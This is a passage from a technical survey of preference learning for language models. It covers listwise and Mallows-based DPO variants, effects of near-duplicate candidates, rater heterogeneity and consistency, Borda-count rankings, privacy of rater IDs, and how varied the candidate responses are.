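Wu and colleagues tested the listwise loss on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses per prompt. They measured agreement with held-out rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. For Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, τ rose from 0.316 with ordinary DPO to 0.362 with the listwise loss, which means the share of pairs ordered correctly rose from roughly 66% to 68%. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, τ fell slightly, from 0.298 to 0.288. The DPO baseline saw only chosen–rejected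 pairs, so the test can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the extra information in the lists.

Their own method, distributionally robust training, takes the same ranked lists but allows for wrong rankings. Its loss is

(1 − ρ) × (loss for the recorded ranking) + ρ × (loss for the worst-case ranking),

where ρ sets the degree of caution and the worst-case ranking is the one that the current model considers least likely. Sorting the responses from lowest to highest score finds it, without a search through all possible orders. In one test, the researchers corrupted every training ranking by moving a lower-ranked response to first place. For the larger model, τ was then 0.039 with DPO, 0.103 with the plain listwise loss and 0.146 with ρ = 0.05. On clean data, this setting reduced τ from 0.362 to 0.347. Doubling ρ to 0.10 gave worse results than the plain listwise loss on both clean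 data and these corrupted rankings, so the setting needs care.

In a second experiment, the policy generated new candidates during training and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained policy's responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. Without the robust term, the larger model won 25.0% of these comparisons after training on pairs and 23.8% after training on lists of four. With the term included at ρ = 0.05, it won 27.7% and 28.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the robust term, which also works with pairs.

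Tang and Feng's Ranked Choice Preference Optimization accepts either a single favourite or the top k of a list. One version uses the first k steps of the listwise DPO loss. The other is based on the Mallows-RMJ model, which uses only the order of the scores. Each place lower in the order multiplies a response's chance of being chosen by a fixed factor φ. With φ = 0.5 and three responses, the chances are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The training loss smooths the jumps that occur when two responses swap places.

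Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on lists of five responses labelled by a reward model. The table gives win rates in per cent on two public benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
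| Mallows-RMJ, one pair per prompt | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

The second and third rows use the same rankings, and keeping each ranking whole did better on every measure. Plackett–Luce's advantage over ordinary DPO is less clear, because on AlpacaEval 2 it disappears after adjusting for length. Mallows-RMJ trained on single pairs did about as well as Plackett–Luce trained on the top two, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the extra feedback. Recording more of the order helped little. With Mallows-RMJ, the unadjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 51.2% for the favourite alone, 53.0% for the top two and 51.1% for the full order, with standard errors of about 1.7 points.

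Katkuri and colleagues also compared whole rankings with the pairs they imply, but in robotics. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that accepts images, ranked three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how far the task had progressed. The researchers trained one reward model on the rankings with Plackett–Luce and another on all the implied pairs with Bradley–Terry, then used each to train the robot. They did this for three tasks, with five random seeds each. The largest gap was on the button-pressing task with lists of five images, where the robot succeeded in 26% of attempts with the Plackett–Luce reward model and 7% with the Bradley–Terry one. After correction for the nine comparisons, neither this gap (p = 0.405) nor any other was statistically significant. With only five seeds, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, because some of the averages had standard errors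 of around 20 points.

Katkuri and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that fitting whole rankings uses large datasets more efficiently than splitting each ranking into pairs. But they also cite later work in which splitting the rankings took less computation and gave better results in practice.

### When other responses change the odds

Under Plackett–Luce, the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the scores of A and B. In the example, the odds are 0.665/0.245 = 2.7 when C is on the list and 0.731/0.269 = 2.7 when it isn't. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) lists three additions to a set of options that are known to change people's relative odds: a near-duplicate of one option, an option similar to it, and a decoy that is clearly worse.

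Near-duplicates are a particular risk here because a language model may write several responses that differ only in wording. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) analyses a population in which 60% of people like one kind of response and 40% another. Suppose the majority likes detailed answers and the minority short ones, and everyone picks a favourite from two detailed answers and one short one. If the majority splits evenly, the detailed answers get 30% each and the short one gets 40%. A Plackett–Luce fit then scores the short answer higher than each detailed one by ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.29, although 60% of people would prefer either detailed answer in a direct comparison.

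Xu, Dong and colleagues proved that training can produce a policy that writes what the minority likes. This happens when the majority's preferred kind of response has a larger average share of the lists containing both kinds than the majority has of the population. If the policy writes that kind 80% of the time and raters see four responses, the threshold is 66%, so a 60% majority is too small. With pairs, the threshold is always 50%. With longer lists, a policy that already writes mostly what people like therefore produces data that count against those responses.

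They also demonstrated the effect with a trained reward model, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters and chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. When trained on pairs with one answer of each kind, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When trained on lists with one concise and three informative answers, it did so in less than 50%. If the odds of choosing a concise answer over an informative one were the same in lists as in pairs, a concise answer that wins 30% of pairs would win only 12.5% of these lists. It still won about 30% of them, and the reward model could fit that data only by giving the concise answer a higher score.

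The paper suggests converting each choice into pairs, but that isn't enough if the rater recorded only a favourite. Pairing the favourite with each of the other three gives the concise answer an average of 0.9 wins and 0.7 losses per list, so it still comes out ahead. A full ranking solves the problem if raters place all the answers of their preferred kind first. The concise answer then has 0.9 wins and 2.1 losses, which gives the correct win rate of 30%. A Plackett–Luce fit to the same full rankings also favours the informative answers, though it predicts that they win 80% of direct comparisons instead of 70%. In this example, the reversal comes from recording only the favourite. Raters for the Community Alignment dataset also chose one response out of four, but the candidates were deliberately varied, so near-duplicates should be less common.

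There is little evidence from real feedback. The Oppenheimer result comes from one prompt, simulated raters and a deliberately lopsided list, although the researchers report similar results for other prompts. Tang and Feng's tests could not reveal the problem because their reward model scores each response separately, so it always puts two responses in the same order regardless of what else is in the list. A language model that ranks a whole list at once may reorder two responses when the rest of the list changes. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) reports that removing one of four options changed how the models of the time ordered the other three, especially when the removed option was the correct answer.

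Collecting only pairs doesn't entirely remove the influence of near-duplicates. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) studied Bradley–Terry scores fitted with a penalty on large values. When the data cover every pair equally, these scores rank responses by their average win rate against all the others, so copies of one response can change the ranking. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, 15% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, B, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 57.5%. Adding a copy of C leaves A at 60% but raises B to 63%, because B beats C 75% of the time.

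Their remedy gives less weight to responses that resemble others. Each response's weight is the share of the feature space that lies closer to it than to any other response, so near-duplicates split one weight between them. They proved that, with these weights, a small change in the candidates causes only a small change in the scores, provided that similar responses have similar true scores and the data give accurate win rates for every pair. Newly written responses lack such win rates, so the researchers also tested the method with only one data point per response and a neural network that computed scores from text features. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates moved the top score from romance to art under the standard method, while the weighted scores barely changed. The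 researchers built the dataset to show the problem, and they say it does not show how common near-duplicates are in practice.

### Models that allow for similar responses

Economists who study travel and shopping have long used models without fixed odds. In nested logit, as *Why Customer Choice Models Matter* (2026) explains, the customer first chooses a group of similar options and then an option within it. In a standard version, the chance of choosing a group is proportional to

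[ Σ exp(r_j/λ) ]^λ,

where the sum covers the options in the group and λ lies between 0 and 1. Three identical responses with score r then have a combined weight of 3^λ × exp(r). With λ = 1, the model is the same as Plackett–Luce and the copies count three times. As λ approaches 0, they count as one, which would fit the Oppenheimer data.

*Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a study of travel choices, points out that nested logit relaxes fixed odds only between groups. Within a group the odds stay fixed, so a near-duplicate can still distort the predicted choice probabilities there. Newly written responses can't be sorted into groups in advance, so a developer would also have to assign each one to a group from its features. Tang and Feng mention nested logit as an available choice model but did not train with it. Mallows-RMJ also lets the odds change, because each response that ranks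 between A and B multiplies the odds of A over B by 1/φ, whether or not it resembles either of them.

Mixed logit instead lets the scores vary from person to person. Each person's odds of choosing one response over another stay the same when a third is added, but the population's odds can change, because a second detailed answer mainly divides the votes of people who like detail. This matches the cause of the failures that Xu, Dong and colleagues describe. To fit such a model, a developer has to estimate how tastes vary across raters, and a ranking of several responses reveals more about one rater's taste than a single comparison does.

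## What is lost when the data do not say who gave each label

A record of wins and losses can hide how much tastes vary. For example, two populations might compare the same two responses, a and b. In one, nobody cares which response they get, and everyone picks at random. In the other, half the people strongly prefer a and half strongly prefer b. If each person gives one label and the data don't say who gave it, both populations produce an even split. Asking more people about the same pair doesn't help, because in either population each new person is equally likely to pick a or b.

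A second label from the same person on the same pair helps distinguish an indifferent population from a divided one. Indifferent people contradict their first answer half the time. In a divided population where everyone has a reward gap of 3 in one direction or the other, each person picks their favourite 95% of the time, and their two answers match 91% of the time.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe two hypothetical responses with the same average value. One is worth 2 to everybody, and the other is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. A developer who multiplies people's scores together, a rule known as Nash welfare, would prefer the first response but can't identify it from one anonymous comparison per person.

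Anonymous data can also mislead a developer who cares only about the average score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which everybody scores one response 0.5. 90% of people score the other response 1, but the remaining 10% find it offensive and score it −10. The offensive response wins 56% of comparisons, although its average score is −0.1, below the other's 0.5. It would also win 56% if everybody mildly preferred it, by 0.24, but then it would have the higher average.

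### Mixtures of raters

Shirali and colleagues divide people into user types, each with one shared reward function. Each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with the rewards of their type, but the combined data generally do not follow such a model. It requires the odds of c beating a to equal the odds of c beating b times the odds of b beating a, and combining types generally breaks this equality.

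Suppose half the raters score a, b and c as 0, 3 and 6, and the other half are indifferent. In the combined data, b beats a and c beats b 73% of the time each, or with odds of 2.65. A Bradley–Terry model would then give c odds of 7.0 over a, or an 88% chance of winning. The actual figure is 75%, because c beats a almost every time among the first group of raters but only 50% of the time among the second.

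The misfit can also be tiny. In Shirali and colleagues' proof, two types score three responses 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4, and the predicted rate is 91.9% while the actual rate is 91.7%. In either case, a developer could detect the misfit only by collecting many comparisons among the same three responses, and newly written responses rarely get that many.

A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model anyway, with unlimited data, ranks responses by their average win rate against the sampled alternatives (the normalised Borda count) instead of by their average reward. The two rankings often coincide, as they did in most cases when Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from Pew Research Center surveys.

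### Why the average is out of reach

Shirali and colleagues take the average reward across user types as the goal. They argue that each person's scores include an arbitrary constant, so adding 10 to all of one person's scores for a prompt shouldn't change the combined ranking. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's scores meet this requirement, and equal weights are the natural choice.

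Nash welfare multiplies people's scores, so adding a constant to one person's scores can change which response ranks higher. If two people score one response 2 and 2, and another 3 and 1, the products are 4 and 3. Adding 10 to the second person's scores changes the products to 24 and 33, which reverses the order. A developer who prefers Nash welfare therefore has to make a further assumption to fix each person's constant.

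In a Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two outputs' scores reflects only how reliably a person picks the one they prefer. Averaging scores across people therefore gives the most influence to those who choose most consistently, whether because they feel strongly or just because they read carefully.

No method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons if there are at least two responses, at least two user types and choice probabilities that vary continuously with the rewards. One proof of this impossibility result uses a population in which few people care about the choice. If everyone prefers a to b by a reward gap of 1, a wins 73% of comparisons. If only one person in a hundred has a preference, with a gap of 100, the average gap is still 1, but a wins only 50.5% of the time. If that 1% prefers b instead, b has the higher average reward and a wins 49.5% of the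 time. Making the group smaller and its preference stronger brings both rates arbitrarily close to 50%, so no sample size that depends only on the average rewards can guarantee a better result than guessing.

### Two labels from one person

DPO treats the population as a single person with the average reward gap. Let Δᵤ be the gap between two responses for type u, and Δ̄ its average across types. DPO assumes that the overall win rate, Eᵤ[σ(Δᵤ)], equals σ(Δ̄). This fails when people differ, because σ is a curve. Shirali and colleagues add the next term of the Taylor expansion that matters:

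Eᵤ[σ(Δᵤ)] ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) · Varᵤ[Δᵤ].

The variance in the last term measures how far the types differ over the gap. The researchers prove that no estimator of the usual kind, which minimises a sum of losses over individual labels, can recover it from anonymous data. It's enough, however, to have labels in pairs that come from the same person. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Train a model J on these pairs. Given any two comparisons, J predicts the chance that one person prefers the second response in both.
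2. Give J the same comparison twice. The result, J₁, estimates the average of σ(Δᵤ)².
3. Give J the comparison and its reverse. The result, J₂, estimates the average of σ(Δᵤ)[1 − σ(Δᵤ)].
4. Add J₁ and J₂ to get the overall win rate, and compute

Varᵤ[Δᵤ] ≈ [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(Δ̄)².

The numerator is the variance of people's choice probabilities, and the denominator converts it into a variance of reward gaps. DPO's implicit reward supplies Δ̄, so training can use the corrected win rate in place of the usual one.

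For example, suppose two equally common types have gaps of 2 and 0. The average gap is 1 and the win rate is 69%, which ordinary DPO converts to a gap of 0.80. With J₁ = 0.513 and J₂ = 0.177, the estimated variance is about 0.95, against a true value of 1, and the corrected formula gives a gap of 1.01. The correction is less reliable in a deeply divided population. If the gaps are 3 and −1, the average is still 1 and the win rate is 61%, but the corrected formula can't produce a rate above 59% for any positive average gap.

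Another difficulty is that J must make predictions for a comparison paired with itself, even if no rater ever judged it twice. With newly written responses, those predictions must come from features of the text. Shirali and colleagues tested the correction only on an artificial task in which prompts and responses are numbers from 1 to 40 and three types of rater prefer different distances between them. Ordinary DPO favoured a compromise distance in the middle, while the best policy favours two distances, one on either side of it. The corrected version moved to those two distances and came closer to the best policy when the researchers made the correction stronger than the theory recommends.

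### Labels from every type

If one person of each type labels every comparison, the developer can use a loss that relies only on the unanimous comparisons and leads to the right policy as the data grow. Under Bradley–Terry, with K equally common types, the odds that everyone picks a rather than everyone picking b are the product of the individual odds. This product is exp(KΔ̄), where Δ̄ is the average reward gap between a and b across types. The developer can therefore apply the DPO loss to the unanimous comparisons, with the implicit reward gap multiplied by K.

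In the example with gaps of 2 and 0, both types pick a 44.0% of the time and both pick b 6.0% of the time. The ratio is 7.39, or exp(2), and halving the exponent gives the correct average gap of 1. This time the result is exact, but it doesn't use the half of the comparisons where the two types disagree. With ten types who are all indifferent, only about one comparison in 500 would be unanimous.

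Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types of rater, any loss that leads to the right policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry raters and covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the policy and its reference. The likelihood of a split vote depends on how the types differ as well as on their average, and a single policy cannot represent those differences. Training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids the problem but requires more training and storage.

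The researchers tested the unanimity method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on a relabelled version of Anthropic HH. They simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. For the baseline, a randomly chosen type labelled each comparison. For the unanimity method, they repeatedly drew labels from all three types until the three agreed. The table shows how often each trained model ranked two test responses in the same order as the true average reward.

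| Trained model | Anonymous labels | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Policy trained directly | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The gain of 4.3 points amounts to 368 test cases. It reflects extra labelling, because each unanimous label took at least three votes and each baseline label took one. A simulation can redraw votes until they match, but real raters who disagree will often keep disagreeing. A developer would also need to know every rater's type in advance, which is easy when length alone defines the types.

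### What a third response adds

Rankings may reveal user types even when the data do not label them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) discusses a claim by Chidambaram and colleagues that binary comparisons cannot identify hidden user types, while preferences among three responses can.

Adding a third response can help distinguish indifference from disagreement. Suppose raters see two detailed answers and a short one. In one population, everyone is indifferent and ranks the answers at random. In the other, half the people rank the short answer first, half rank it last, and everyone is indifferent between the detailed answers. Every pairwise win rate is 50% in both populations, but the short answer is ranked in the middle a third of the time in the first population and never in the second. Recording only each person's favourite would also distinguish them, since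 a third of people in the first population and half in the second choose the short answer.

A ranking of three helps because it contains several choices known to come from the same person. According to Halpern and colleagues, Chidambaram and colleagues showed that one comparison per rater is not enough to recover the whole distribution of types, but two are. The result assumes that each type's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that some further structural conditions hold. Another group obtained a similar result when raters choose the best of three.

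These assumptions matter more for generated text than for a fixed pool. If the features omit something that raters care about, the method will identify the wrong types. Decoys and near-duplicates can shift a single person's odds of choosing one output over another, and the fitted model may include a group of people who don't exist to account for the shift. Chidambaram and colleagues also developed a version of DPO that learns the types and a policy for each type at the same time. Shirali and colleagues object that its training procedure is complex and is not guaranteed to find the right answer.

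### Why people disagree

Even a developer who can measure disagreement still has to decide what to do about it, and that depends on the cause.

| Cause | What would reveal it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences in taste or values | People repeat their own choices but differ from one another | Personalise, or balance the groups' interests |
| An underspecified prompt | People agree once the request is clear | Ask the user what they meant |
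| No preference, hidden by a forced choice | Raters choose a tie when they can | Record a tie |
| Error or inattention | The same person reverses their choice | Collect more labels |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why raters disagree, using two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

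The researchers then read samples of these disagreements. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages overlap. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, formatting to 20% and 32%, underspecified prompts to 20% and 22%, and false statements and other errors to 14% and 24%. One underspecified prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described what such a server does, and the other imitated its command line.

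Most of these disagreements therefore seem to come from more than carelessness. But the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters, and they agreed only moderately with each other about them. A disagreement over length could also reflect a stable taste or a passing mood, and labels from four different people aren't enough to tell which.

Reward models' scores tend not to show when raters disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard models predicted nearly as clear a winner when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority's choice. A model that predicted a range of scores for each response was better at distinguishing the pairs raters disagreed on from those they agreed on.

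### What different kinds of feedback can separate

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which explanations a given kind of feedback can separate. They define three quantities for each pair of responses:

- μ is the overall direction, meaning the chance that a random person prefers a minus the chance that they prefer b.
- τ is lasting disagreement, meaning the variance across people of that same difference for each individual.
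- α is the average chance that a person has no strict preference, because the responses are tied, for example, or impossible to compare.

If people without a preference toss a fair coin when they have to choose, anonymous forced choices reveal only μ. For example, if a wins 70% of the time, μ is 0.4, but α can be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ can be as low as 0 or as high as 0.84.

Asking people the same question twice reveals τ. It is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person contradicts themselves. If one output wins 70% of the time, two people disagree 42% of the time. If people also contradict themselves 42% of the time, τ is 0 and none of the disagreement is lasting. If they do so only 20% of the time, τ is 0.44. Letting people abstain reveals α directly, and a developer needs both kinds of feedback to learn all three quantities.

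In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues tried to choose the right response to disagreement: averaging out noise, personalising, or asking for more information. With 512 anonymous labels per pair, they did little better than guessing. Adding small numbers of repeated questions and labels with an abstain option made their choices reliable. However, the simulated people followed the model exactly, and the formal guarantee requires far more data. For a single comparison under the same conditions, 95% confidence requires about 36,000 forced choices, 9,000 repeated questions and 570 labels with an abstain option. With newly written responses, a developer would have to pool many similar comparisons to collect that many labels.

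Raters who are asked the same question again may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes random choices look like firm preferences.

### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels express no real preference. They draw on a 1964 study by Converse, who found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. To look for similar inconsistency in AI data, they compared the scores, from 0 to 100, that one person gave to similar material.

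In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the scores differed by that much in 240 of 673 cases (36%). The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem, because in four of the seven pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other. In the three pairs whose prompts had the same meaning, 17% of the differences exceeded 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

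The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where the same rater scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. The researchers classified 25 of them as "non-attitudes", meaning the content offered no basis for a preference. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed another 14 cases to preferences that people construct on the spot, four to confusion about the task, and one to a real but unsettled opinion. The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of these 44 cases but under 4% of the 683 cases in the PRISM comparison.

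Dropping inconsistent raters can change the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, and removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency rather than purely random. Another possible explanation is that the filter partly selects people with strict views, since somebody who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

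Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among raters who passed attention checks. They also argue against relying on a better statistical model of noise, because empty labels and labels that depend on the wording need different treatment, and a single noise term would obscure the difference.

Both datasets contain ratings, so the percentages can't be applied directly to comparisons. A person whose score for the same greeting changes from 10 to 100 might still choose the same one of two greetings every time. Raters who are each consistent may also disagree for reasons other than their values. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can give the same ratings each time they are asked, and clearer instructions might remove their disagreement.

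### Fair treatment without rater information

Some methods accept anonymous data and aim for a guarantee that holds whoever gave the labels. Halpern and colleagues describe such a guarantee for average reward. They assume that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that people follow Bradley–Terry, with reward gaps multiplied by a sharpness η. If each person gives one comparison and η is large, then for every method there is some population in which the best achievable average reward is about η/2 times what the method delivers. This worst-case ratio is about η/2 for Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. It is at least about η for standard RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Typical losses may be much smaller.

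Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for proportionality. If a quarter of people like one response best, the policy should produce it about a quarter of the time. Pairwise data can't reveal these shares, but they do put upper limits on them. The people whose favourite is A can't outnumber those who prefer A to B, or those who prefer A to C. The method therefore finds each response's lowest win rate against any alternative and sets the policy's probabilities in proportion to these rates.

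Suppose again that 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, while 15% rank them B, C, A and 25% rank them C, B, A. The lowest win rates of A, B and C against either of the other responses are 60%, 40% and 25%, which add up to 125%. Dividing each rate by this total gives probabilities of 48%, 32% and 20%. Each response therefore gets at least 80% of the share of people who rank it first, whereas a policy that maximised the Bradley–Terry score would always produce A.

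The method assumes that every rater has a fixed, strict ranking, so it treats noise in the labels as real differences of opinion. If 30% of raters mistakenly prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, the policy will give the wrong answer 30% of the time.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The worst-served group got 49% of its proportional share, compared with 0% under RLHF, but the win rate against a randomly chosen film fell from 78% to 60%. They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model using comparisons from GPT-4.1. When the groups differed in preferred style, the worst-served group got 50% of its share, compared with 38% under DPO, and the win rate barely changed. When the groups differed in expertise, it got 14%, compared with 13% under DPO. The lowest win rate is easy to find in a fixed pool of 20 films, but a model has to predict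 it for newly written responses.

### The privacy cost of rater IDs

Replacing a rater's name with an ID code still links their choices into a profile, and a series of choices between answers about health, religion or politics can reveal a lot about them. The risk is greater if the dataset includes demographic details, as PRISM does, or prompts that raters wrote about their own lives, because these may identify the rater. Releasing the labels without IDs reduces this risk, but outside researchers then can't check whether each rater was consistent.

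Some methods need very little linking. The DPO correction and the measure of lasting disagreement need only pairs of labels from the same person. A developer could give each pair its own code and delete the record of which pairs came from the same person, so that no profile would contain more than two answers. Screening for inconsistent raters takes a longer history, but the developer can do it before release and then remove the IDs. A model of one person's tastes usually needs many of that person's labels, so the developer has less scope to break the links.

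## How the choice of candidate responses changes what is learned

A rater can choose only among the responses shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of people who tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some want an answer that appeals to their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, the comparisons do not measure this preference, however many raters take part.

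*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) divides the process behind preference data into four parts: a distribution of prompts, two sources of responses (often the same model), and the raters' choices. The developer controls everything except the raters' choices, so the same raters can produce very different datasets. When raters disagree, the same responses can even rank differently across these datasets.

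### The normalised Borda count

The candidates affect the ranking through the normalised Borda count. For a prompt x, let D be the distribution from which the developer drew the alternatives. The count for a response y is its average chance of winning against them:

NBC(y|x) = E[ P(a randomly chosen rater prefers y to y′) ], with y′ drawn from D.

Shirali and colleagues prove, adapting an earlier result, that DPO ranks responses in this order when data are unlimited. Let g(y) be DPO's implicit reward. At the minimum of the loss, changing any single g(y) slightly makes no difference, which requires

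Σ D(y′) σ(g(y) − g(y′)) = Σ D(y′) P(y beats y′),

where both sums run over all alternatives y′. The right-hand side is the normalised Borda count. The left-hand side is the win rate that the fitted model predicts, and it rises with g(y). A response with a higher count must therefore have a higher implicit reward.

If everyone shared one reward function, D would not affect the order, because a better response wins more often against any alternative. With several user types, it can. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types, A and B:

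| | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Response 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the combined population, response 2 beats response 1 in 50.2% of comparisons, but response 1 beats response 3 more often than response 2 does (57.5% against 52.0%). The more often response 3 appears as the alternative, the more this advantage raises response 1's Borda count relative to response 2's. The next table shows the normalised Borda counts when responses 1 and 2 are equally common among the remaining candidates.

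| Share of response 3 | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50.05% | 50.14% |
| 4% | 50.20% | 50.18% |
| 33% | 52.4% | 50.7% |

Raising the share of response 3 from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, although nobody's preferences have changed. The margins in the first two rows are too small to detect with a realistic dataset, but with equal shares response 1 leads by 1.7 points. Collecting more data would only make the developer more confident that response 1 is better, even though response 2 has the highest average reward.

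The order also depends on how consistently raters choose. If they were less consistent, as though every reward gap were half as large, response 2 would lead by 52.2% to 51.3% with equal shares.

To see how often sampling could matter, Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They treated political groups as user types and estimated each group's reward for an answer option from the share of people who chose it. They then searched for the smallest departure from equal sampling that would change the ranking by normalised Borda count. They found one for 306 questions (20%), and in 136 cases the top option changed.

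In half of the 306 questions, a total variation distance below 0.23 was enough. This distance is the share of probability that must move between options. If four options start at 25% each, moving 23 points could leave one at 2% and another at 48%.

In one example, 5,101 people were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When the options were sampled equally, "not too likely" had the highest normalised Borda count, even though each political group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Sampling at a distance of 0.2 from equal was enough to change which option had the highest count.

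The search looked for the most disruptive change, so the 20% figure measures how often a reversal is possible, not how often one would happen. A survey designer is also unlikely to show one option 24 times as often as another by accident, but a language model can easily produce such an imbalance because its training determines how often it writes each kind of response.

### Similar answers from 21 models

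Zhang and colleagues compared the variety in models' answers with the variety in people's preferences. They surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for tips on public speaking, and chose one of four responses to each. One was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and a balanced one in between.

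The analysis used two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. Choosing a traditional or survival response scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one 1. Each person's position on a scale was their average score, excluding choices of the default answer. In all five countries, substantial numbers of people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

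The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts 20 times each. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response that people had seen, and the researchers scored the models in the same way. In English, nearly all the models' scores were towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the scales. Only 41% of human preference scores overlapped with the models' scores, meaning that they were at least as high as the lowest model score on both scales. The models' answers leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

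The 41% figure describes where the models' answers fall on two broad scales, and it depends on a model judge that agreed with the researchers' own labels in 80% to 91% of cases. The other 59% of people did not necessarily dislike the models' answers. When choosing among four responses, people picked the default Llama answer 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, with the other countries in between, compared with 25% for random choice.

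For preference learning, the contents of a typical candidate set matter more. When a model wrote four responses independently, only 15% of sets included a traditional response and 30% included one expressing survival values, averaged across models. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, had no consistent effect. Models can vary their wording a great deal while expressing the same values.

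### Asking for contrasting responses

Zhang and Ranganath prove a result that shows how much this lack of variety can cost. Suppose a developer samples pairs of responses from a model and fine-tunes the model on the preferred one from each pair. With perfect training, the new model beats the original with probability

1/2 + 2 · E[ Var(NBC(y|x)) ],

where the variance is across the original model's responses to a prompt, the average is over prompts, and the original model also supplies the alternatives. If half the responses are of a kind that everyone prefers, the new model wins 62.5% of the time. If only 5% are of that kind, it wins 52.4% of the time, and if none are, it wins 50%.

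Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They used a single prompt that asked one model to write four responses representing diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%, although the prompt named neither kind of value.

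They then tested whether models could learn more from such sets, using 5,463 training prompts and 608 test prompts from PRISM. The candidates came from three sources:

- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, writing each response independently
- the 21 models that wrote PRISM's original responses, also independently
- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with negatively correlated sampling

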